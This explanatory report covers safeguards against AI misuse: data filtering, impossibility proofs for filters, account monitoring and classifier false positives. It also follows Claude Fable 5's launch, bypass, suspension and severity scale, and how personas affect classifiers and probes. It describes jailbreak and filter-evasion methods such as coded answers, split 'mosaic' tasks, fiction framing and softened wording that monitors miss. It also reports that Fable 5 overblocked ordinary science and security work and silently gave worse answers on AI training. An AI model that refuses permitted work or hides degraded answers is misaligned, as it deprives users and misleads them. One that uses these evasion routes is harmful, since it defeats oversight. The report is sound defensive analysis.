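Anyone who downloads a model can leave out the developer's classifiers and remove its other protections through further training. *Deep Ignorance* reports that at most a few hundred steps of such training consistently undid earlier protections built into a model.

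Its researchers filtered the training data instead, in these steps:

1. A language model read about 24,000 documents on biological threats and listed their key terms.
2. A simple program searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. More than 90% contained fewer and stayed in.
3. In the strict version, the researchers removed every document that the search had found. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed some of them and kept those it judged harmless.
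4. The researchers trained new models from scratch on what remained.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training and caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with protections added after training. Circuit breakers, one such protection, quickly failed even when the further training used harmless encyclopedia text, but the same training did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

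Still, 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors. The researchers argue that good data is harder to obtain than computing power. The test questions and documents they used, which cover related but fairly harmless biology, cost more than $200,000 to create.

A model that lacks knowledge can still use it when somebody supplies it. In a test of 1,000 questions, each prompt included a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit of filtering. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented the models from using the passages. Filtering and circuit breakers therefore make up for each other's weaknesses, but none of the combinations resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

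Filtering also seems to remove dangerous knowledge but not harmful behaviour. Models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to make toxic, and some were easier to jailbreak. One proposed explanation is that models learn detailed science from a small share of documents but need no precise facts to be abusive. If so, filtering could leave a chemist persona with no dangerous chemistry to share, but it wouldn't prevent a cruel persona.

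Later work goes further than filtering out documents. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It removed medical text from the main training data and added occasional training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. Retraining a billion-parameter model to match an unfiltered model on medical text then took over 20 times as much data as it did after filtering alone.

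These models were all small, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls data filtering one of the most durable defences for open models. It adds that researchers have not established which training content produces which abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also ranks strict filtering as the hardest protection to undo so far, but describes safeguarding open models as an unsolved problem.

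### What do the impossibility proofs show?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) try to prove in *LLM Censorship* that filters that judge text by its meaning must fail. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem shows that if some programs do a certain thing, such as steal passwords, and others don't, no general method can correctly determine for every possible program whether it does. A perfect filter for harmful code would be such a method, so it cannot exist.

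The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real ones. It also rules out only a filter that judges every program correctly. A cautious filter can reject any program it cannot verify, though it will block many harmless ones.

Their second proof covers answers of limited length and makes three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that the user describes.
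- The user may know a code that the filter does not.
- A coded text is forbidden if the reader can turn it back into a forbidden text.

Under these assumptions, a filter that reads only answers must allow everything or nothing. Suppose it allows a certain poem and forbids the bakery's recipe. Some code turns the recipe into that poem. The filter cannot tell whether the poem is only a poem or the recipe in code, so it must forbid the poem as well. The same reasoning applies to every other text it allows. If P is the set of permitted texts and Σⁿ is the set of all texts of up to n tokens, then

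P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

Deployed systems meet these assumptions only in part. Tests on Claude Opus 4 showed that elaborate codes make models much less accurate. A user who doesn't have the recipe also can't describe a code that turns the recipe into one particular poem, so they have to rely on general-purpose codes. An exchange classifier also reads the prompt, where the user would normally explain the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict proof does not cover filters that combine inputs and outputs, and they did not consider filters that read activations. Anthropic's rule against unintelligible conversations also avoids the problem, but it will block some harmless codes.

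Glukhov and colleagues also describe a "mosaic", in which a user assembles harmful content from permitted answers. In principle, a filter that allowed only two different answers could still leak any text one binary digit at a time. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight digits each, would take 16,000 answers. A realistic mosaic uses larger pieces, and the user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. Experts can do this more easily than the novices whom many safeguards aim to stop.

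*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have less computing power than the model they guard. Its main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a fixed number of calculations that must be done in sequence. Suppose a filter can do 1,000 calculations per prompt and the model can do a million. The model can then read a message that takes 100,000 calculations to open, but the filter can't.

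Roughly, if time-lock puzzles exist, the theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model, and some source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Two further versions also cover slower filters, but they require a model that shares a secret or a key with the attacker.

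Deployed filters usually do have less computing power than the main model. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) points out that a filter that needed as much computing power as the main model would defeat its purpose, since a company could use the filter as the model. The assumption about the model is much less realistic. The theorem establishes that some vulnerable model exists, not that Claude or GPT would open such a puzzle and follow the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but reply that attackers have often exploited weaknesses that once looked artificial, as in the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network.

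The proof also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. A probe reads activations after the model has begun to interpret the prompt, so the proof does not cover probes. This is a theoretical reason to combine probes with separate classifiers, but it does not guarantee that a probe will work.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. In their setting, harm depends on a standard that neither the model nor the filter can consult. They accept that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise, as it often is in plain weapon-making instructions. Their example of a harder case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. The result is therefore more relevant to hidden discrimination or manipulation than to the weapons questions that today's strongest filters target.

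Both papers show that, under certain conditions, filters cannot guarantee safety. Neither estimates how often a real filter fails, so a filter can be well worth using even if a proof applies to it. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat harmful output as a computer security problem and use access controls and user monitoring as well as filters.

### Monitoring accounts instead of single conversations

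In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone would stop such attacks. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

The simplest monitor counts how often each account triggers a classifier. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, an ordinary user who sends 1,000 messages will trigger it 0.5 times on average. Someone who develops an attack by trial and error may trigger it hundreds of times before one attempt works. The monitor adds up these failed attempts, whereas the classifier judges each one separately. The institute's test accounts were exempt from bans, but it expects that repeated flags would have led to a ban on a standard account.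 However, false positives are not spread evenly across users. A chemist might trigger the classifier far more often than others, so a count alone is weak evidence of bad intent.

Counting flags also does little against a split task, because the parts may never trigger the classifier. Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, records what each user has obtained instead. Experts first list the components of a harmful project. After each session, a language model marks every component that the answers supplied with a 1 and the rest with a 0. Magnet then combines the sessions:

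V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₖ

Here vⱼ is the list of marks for session j, and a component in V is 1 if any session supplied it. If the bakery's recipe has three components and two sessions produce (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), V is (1, 0, 1), so the sessions have supplied two of the three components. Repeated or harmless sessions don't change V. The system flags the user when the share of components supplied passes a threshold.

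Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios against two detectors, one that judged each session alone and one that kept each user's 20 most suspicious messages. Magnet's last figure follows from its other published scores.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

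Most of the gain came from looking across sessions at all, since Magnet caught only slightly more than the detector with 20 messages. But when the researchers repeated one session 25 times to crowd out the others, Magnet still caught 66% of attacks, compared with 43% for the other detector.

A larger share of Magnet's alarms would be false in real traffic, where attackers are rare. If half the test scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the rest. At that rate, 1,000 users including one attacker would produce about 36 false alarms and a three-in-four chance of flagging the attacker, so only about one alarm in 50 would be right. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because the test's harmless scenarios included failed attacks. Even so, such a monitor seems better suited to choosing cases for human review than to banning people automatically.

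Brown and colleagues had similar results with a monitor that kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts. With Llama 3 70B, the monitor raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. An attacker who mixed in many harmless prompts could still increase false positives considerably. Both studies assume the attacker keeps using one account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details or devices but did not test this. If someone divides a task among several companies' models, no single company can link the parts.

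Companies already act on patterns across traffic. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of the company's bans. Google reports that its systems recognised a campaign of over 100,000 prompts in real time, although the apparent aim was to copy Gemini's reasoning rather than obtain dangerous information. Neither case shows how many campaigns went unnoticed. A ban also does little to stop an attacker who can easily open a new account.

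Identity checks make new accounts harder to get and supply some of the information the text lacks. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security workers more permissive models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants go through a government ID check and that members who do not meet the account-security rules return to standard access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* limits members to working on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

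An ID check confirms who someone is, but not whether they have permission to test a particular server. Its main benefit may be that a person who has given their real name has more to lose by lying. It could also make stricter filters for everyone else more acceptable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests going further by giving the public a model trained on filtered data and trusted users a fully capable one.

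All these measures require a company between the user and the model. Cisco Talos watched one attacker give up on a model that kept refusing and switch to an uncensored one, which completed the task without question.

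## How much legitimate use is blocked, and what did the release of Claude Fable 5 show?

Safeguards that affect fewer than 0.1% of ordinary conversations can still block a lot of legitimate work in biology and computer security. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked many harmless requests in both fields. The US government still restricted the model three days later because of a narrow bypass, although Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks and given verified security workers more freedom, but its published figures don't show how much legitimate work the safeguards still block.

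### Why most flagged exchanges are harmless

Suppose 10 million exchanges pass through a filter and 100 of them are harmful. The filter flags 0.05% of all exchanges, about the refusal rate of the production system in Constitutional Classifiers++, and catches 90 of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,910 | 5,000 |
| Allowed | 10 | 9,994,990 | 9,995,000 |

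The filter catches 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags only about one harmless exchange in 2,000, but only 90 of the 5,000 exchanges it flags, or 1.8%, are harmful. This is because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. For half of the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only 90 harmless exchanges, or one in 111,000.

The average doesn't show which users the false positives affect. If all 4,910 were in the 1% of exchanges that concern biology or computer security, the filter would wrongly block about 4.9% of those exchanges.

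### How wide should the safety margin be?

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges, but each extra one costs more false positives. In this invented example, the middle row is the filter described above:

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 500 | 12% |
| Middle | 10 | 4,910 | 1.8% |
| Low | 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

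Lowering the threshold from high to middle blocks about 220 more harmless exchanges for each additional harmful one caught, and lowering it from middle to low blocks more than 10,000.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful request through and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

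p · M > (1 − p) · F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests it blocks near that threshold will be harmless.

This is the reasoning behind a safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a developer deliberately blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the margin helps against jailbreaks. If a disguise lowers a dangerous request's classifier score from 0.85 to 0.65, the request gets past a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.5. Anthropic calls it a minor jailbreak when a user gets a request inside the margin past the classifier, because the answer is unlikely to do harm.

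Under the formula, the best threshold also depends on two factors that mattered in the Fable 5 case. Sending a blocked request to a weaker model reduces F, which justifies a wider margin. If an attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere, M is smaller and the margin should be narrower.

### The launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software.

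Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic made the safety margin for cybersecurity much wider than in any earlier launch, and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% in the example, because one session may contain many exchanges.

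The effect on science was much larger. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were.

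Falling back to a weaker model hurts the user less than a refusal, but it still reduces performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards affected roughly 15% of the tasks. The two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough measure of the loss.

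For one subject, help with training advanced language models, Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers without telling users. After a strong backlash, Anthropic replaced this within days by openly switching these requests to Opus. A silent intervention is worse for legitimate users because they can't tell a safeguard from an ordinary mistake, so they don't know to try another tool.

### Export controls and suspension

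Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. With these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the White House, according to WireByte's *US Bans Fable 5* (2026).

On Friday 12 June, at about 5:30 p.m. in Washington, the government told Anthropic by letter that both models would fall under export controls. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

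The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. This blocked all legitimate use of Fable 5, although its users could still use older Claude models.

### How serious was the bypass?

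The government was concerned about national security. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reports that Amazon's findings made the White House worry about China's access to the model. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the White House had raised Chinese access with the company, which already prohibits use of its products in China.

Officials had some reason for alarm, whatever they said in those calls. Fable 5 had the same abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without safeguards, and someone had bypassed part of those safeguards within three days. There was also no agreed method for judging whether a bypass exposed something minor or the model's most dangerous abilities. This was a good reason to investigate quickly, but a weaker one for cutting off every foreign user first.

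Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. When the company later tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

If those tests are right, Amazon's findings gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. Reproducing the reported results also doesn't rule out that the same method would have worked on harder vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find, though Anthropic states that the method exposed no such ability.

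WireByte lists Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how researchers report software vulnerabilities, among the outside experts who supported the company's interpretation. She had reviewed parts of Amazon's report, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, so her view carries more weight than one based only on news coverage. Cybersecurity researchers also signed an open letter calling the government's move dangerous, as SentiSense's *US Bans Fable 5 Release Due to Alleged National Security Concerns* reports.

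### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for about two weeks and trained a new classifier. It blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If weaker models really can do the same things, M in the earlier formula is small and this tradeoff is questionable. It makes more sense as a precaution against stronger versions of the method, or as a concession to get the model back.

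The 99% figure applies only to that method. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their view of the old safeguards is striking because CAISI is part of the department that had imposed the export controls.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and notify the government of malicious activity. By then OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request.

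### Did anyone find a universal jailbreak?

Critics who called Fable 5 "jailbroken" were right in the sense that prompts had produced answers its classifiers should have stopped. Saying that it has a universal jailbreak is a much stronger claim, and no one seems to have published confirmation of one.

The best-known jailbreak claim came from the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, who reported getting past the safeguards by combining disguised text with fiction. Resilient Cyber calls this an "alleged" jailbreak. A few harmful answers posted online would not show that the method is universal.

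More systematic tests found no universal jailbreak. An external bounty programme before launch produced none in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic repeated on 30 June that nobody had discovered one, and FAR.AI's leaderboard test in July also found none.

The most serious contrary evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute, which made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before launch. Its experts have broken other strong systems within hours, so with more time they may well have completed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

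In September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1. This assurance is narrower because a jailbreak can be serious without reaching the top level of the company's severity scale.

### Four classes of cyber use

After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block. It sorts requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders:

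| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't | Block until the company can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
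| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow |

Professional security testers do the work in the second class every day. When the classifier blocks a tester hired by the website's owner, it blocks legitimate work. Anthropic doesn't count this as a false positive, because it designed the classifier to block such work. The false-positive rate could therefore fall without addressing professional testers' main complaint.

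The classes also complicate Anthropic's description of Amazon's findings as routine defensive work. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find is low-risk dual use, but writing exploits is in the high-risk class, even though every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit in this case. The classes are based on the type of task, while the harm also depends on what attackers can already do.

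### How the severity scale works

To judge that second question, Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with its Glasswing partners. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The score has four axes:

- Capability gain (G) is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 means that it gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
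- Breadth (B) is the number of different targets and tasks the same method works on. A method that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation (W) is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability (D) is how easily an attacker can get hold of the method. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets 0.

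To score a jailbreak, an assessor works through these steps:

1. Score the capability gain. If G is 0, stop and assign CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, calculate G + B + W + D and convert the total to a level.
3. Raise the level if the total understates the danger, for example because there is no quick fix. The assessor may not lower it.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a simple database attack like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

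### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of Java programs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. But breadth would be 0 if the method found only this flaw, and discoverability would be 0 if a trusted researcher kept the method secret. The total might then be modest even though this was one of the most dangerous software flaws in years. In the third step, an assessor can correct for this by raising the level for a new critical flaw in widely used software, even when the method is narrow.

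If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, it does the same thing as a model that found the flaw before it was public, but G is 0 because the flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it. The assessor stops at CJS-0, however easy or well known the jailbreak is.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's bypass would be CJS-0 if weaker models can match everything it produced. Almost the whole dispute between Anthropic and the government is therefore about one axis, and an official who had no access to the comparison tests on 12 June could not have scored it.

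The scale measures what a jailbreak adds to what other models can already do. This helps in deciding how urgently to fix the jailbreak, but it doesn't show when the general level of danger has risen. If several companies release models that can do something dangerous, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in the next model scores 0, and no company has to treat its own failure as serious.

Adding the scores can also give the same total to jailbreaks that seem to deserve different ratings. A jailbreak with G = 1 and 2 on each other axis totals 7, as does one with G = 4 and 1 on each other axis. The first gives attackers slight help that is fairly easy to obtain, while the second gives expert-level help that is harder to obtain. An assessor could still rate the second higher.

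### Who should do the scoring?

The draft scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber welcomes a common language but warns that CVSS scores worked badly as the main guide to what to fix first, because they leave out where the flawed software runs. The same jailbreak matters much more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot, and the draft scale has no axis for where a model is deployed.

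Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies running a scale that rates their own products. Researchers who report jailbreaks have a similar complaint. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that companies listen but dispute the severity and set their own timetable for fixes. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several of these companies.

CNAS (2026), an American think tank, urged the government to set up a central process for collecting reports of jailbreaks, assessing their severity and choosing a proportionate response. With such a process, officials might have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before acting. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades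 jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It may give companies common terms for describing jailbreaks, but it doesn't answer the objection about self-assessment.

### Defenders who get blocked

Defenders complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later listed incident response as benign, so these were false positives even by the company's own definition. When Resilient Cyber asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, for an article on jailbreak severity, its request also went to Opus.

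These are individual cases, and people who get blocked are more likely to speak up than people who don't. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, also told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Anthropic's main remedy is to check who is asking. In July, its Cyber Verification Program covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so passing the check did nothing for someone blocked on Fable 5. In August the company widened access to Mythos 5 and offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, as described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Since October, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the programme has had three tiers:

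| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

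Approved users get looser safeguards on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Fable is not included, but these users can access the same underlying model through Mythos.

To pass the checks, individuals must show a government ID. A small testing firm that lacks recognised accreditation needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. For Red Team Access, an organisation's own testers must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These checks help Anthropic distinguish a hired tester from a thief, who can send identical requests, although it still relies partly on the applicant's word.

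Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tier, so someone who works alone writing exploits for bug bounties may remain blocked. People on the free plan can't apply, and a security firm needs separate approval before it uses the programme for clients. Approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work. The lowest tier also includes incident response and malware analysis, which Anthropic had classed as benign or nearly so in July. That suggests its classifiers still interrupt work they are supposed to allow.

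### Have false positives fallen?

The clearest improvement came in August, when an update cut biology blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), researchers rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now usually get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

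Anthropic reduced fallbacks partly by making its classifier better at separating harmless questions from risky ones, and partly by narrowing its safety margin so that it blocks less. It checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful content, but the announcement gives no miss rates, so readers can't tell how much protection the company gave up.

The cybersecurity safeguards improved later and by less. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Kelly quotes the company's wording, which limits the figure to users of Claude Code, its programming tool, and compares Fable 5.1 with the previous safeguards on Fable 5.

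That comparison matters because the classifier added after the Amazon report had increased false positives. Suppose there were 10 cyber interventions per 1,000 sessions at launch and 20 after the new classifier was added. A 60% cut would bring them to 8, only 20% below the launch level. The 60% figure also includes correct interventions, so it is not a false-positive rate.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. But the company kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at cyber tasks, and Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of the less capable Opus 5.

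## Do these safeguards really work the same under every persona?

These safeguards probably don't work the same under every persona. Related tests suggest that the framing of a request affects most of them, but no published experiment appears to have put the same harmful requests under many personas and compared how often classifiers, probes and circuit breakers catch them. Defences that act on the persona can prevent some harms that content filters miss, but they are weak against harmful requests that suit a helpful, professional character.

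A safeguard is fully independent of persona if

P(caught | content, persona) = P(caught | content)

for every persona. If it catches 95% of dangerous chemistry answers from the assistant, it should also catch 95% of them when a pirate gives the same facts. A safeguard can fall short of this and still be useful, provided that its catch rate for the worst persona is high enough.

### Classifiers read the story too

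A separate classifier has its own weights, so a prompt that changes the main model's character does not change the classifier. But the classifier still receives the role-play text as input. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a prompt classifier, reports that its classifier missed some harmful requests inside elaborate fictional or role-play narratives. The paper suggests that long, sophisticated stories dilute the signs of harm, but it gives examples rather than a miss rate for each persona.

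Fiction can also make it unclear whether a request is harmful. A novelist may want a poisoner to sound competent without needing a usable dose, and the prompt may not show whether the user wants a convincing character or the dose itself.

The closest controlled test varies wording instead of persona. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests in an indirect, a direct and a blunt form with the same intent. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then ran seven detectors on the prompts, each set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The last column covers the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one.

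| Detector | Flagged when indirect | Flagged when blunt | Missed out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 76% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 94% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 99% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 87% | 261 |

The first four detectors are text classifiers, and the rest use the model's activations. All of them did worst on the wording the model was most likely to answer. Combining them helped little because they tended to miss the same requests.

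A request inside a story often leaves its purpose unstated, so personas may well have a similar effect. But Karne did not test personas, and all seven detectors judged only the request. A classifier that also reads the answer has more information to use.

Training can make a classifier less dependent on wording. When Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of the harmful requests, the classifier caught 98% of the indirect requests that the model would answer, up from 24%. But it also began flagging 16% of harmless indirect requests. After Karne added harmless requests in all three versions to the training data, that figure fell to 1.1%, and the classifier still caught 89% of the harmful ones.

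*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same idea to role-play by putting harmful and harmless requests into the same frames, including personas, so that the classifier can't infer the right label from the frame. This is a sensible way to build a persona-agnostic classifier, but it can't guarantee good results on a character unlike any in the training data.

### Does a persona shift what a probe reads?

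Models' representations of harm and refusal are partly separate, so the effect of a persona on a probe may depend on where the probe reads. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this on 15 open models, using requests that other researchers had reworded, framed persuasively or wrapped in jailbreaks.

The signal that Latent Guard reads at the end of the user's request was largely independent of whether the model would refuse, but it detected harm poorly. Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts at that point, while the models' own refusals caught 32% with the same number of false alarms. Just before the answer, Latent Guard caught 44%, but its score closely followed the model's decision to refuse. Role-play weakens that decision, so a probe that reads just before the answer could fail along with the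 refusal it is supposed to back up.

Mishra and colleagues also put harmful and harmless requests into the same kinds of jailbreak. They scored Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 by adding the share of harmful prompts each one missed to the share of harmless prompts it flagged, so lower is better and guessing scores 1. Latent Guard scored between 0.78 and 0.96 on every model, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.50. This weakens the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that Latent Guard caught far more persuasion jailbreaks than Llama Guard 3.

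The most direct test of a probe under different personas is in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and trained a linear probe to predict how strongly it favoured each one. They then paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics and gave the model prewritten answers that complied. On average, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones with the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher with an evil persona.

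A probe that used a separate text model's representations of the same conversations did not show the reversal. It still scored harmful tasks lower, though the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01. The reversal therefore seems to come from how the main model evaluates a task in character, not just from the words in the conversation.

This probe measured preferences, and nobody has shown that a probe for harmful content reverses in the same way. But because the assistant dislikes nearly everything dangerous, a probe trained on its conversations could learn to detect what the current character dislikes instead of what is dangerous, and would then give the opposite result for a villain.

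Some evidence is more reassuring. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that probes for harmful behaviour performed better than chance when transferred between differently fine-tuned models, in all 30 pairings. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that some harm-related activations persist even when a jailbreak succeeds. But a probe can perform well above chance and still make far too many mistakes for a system that must leave 99.9% of ordinary traffic alone.

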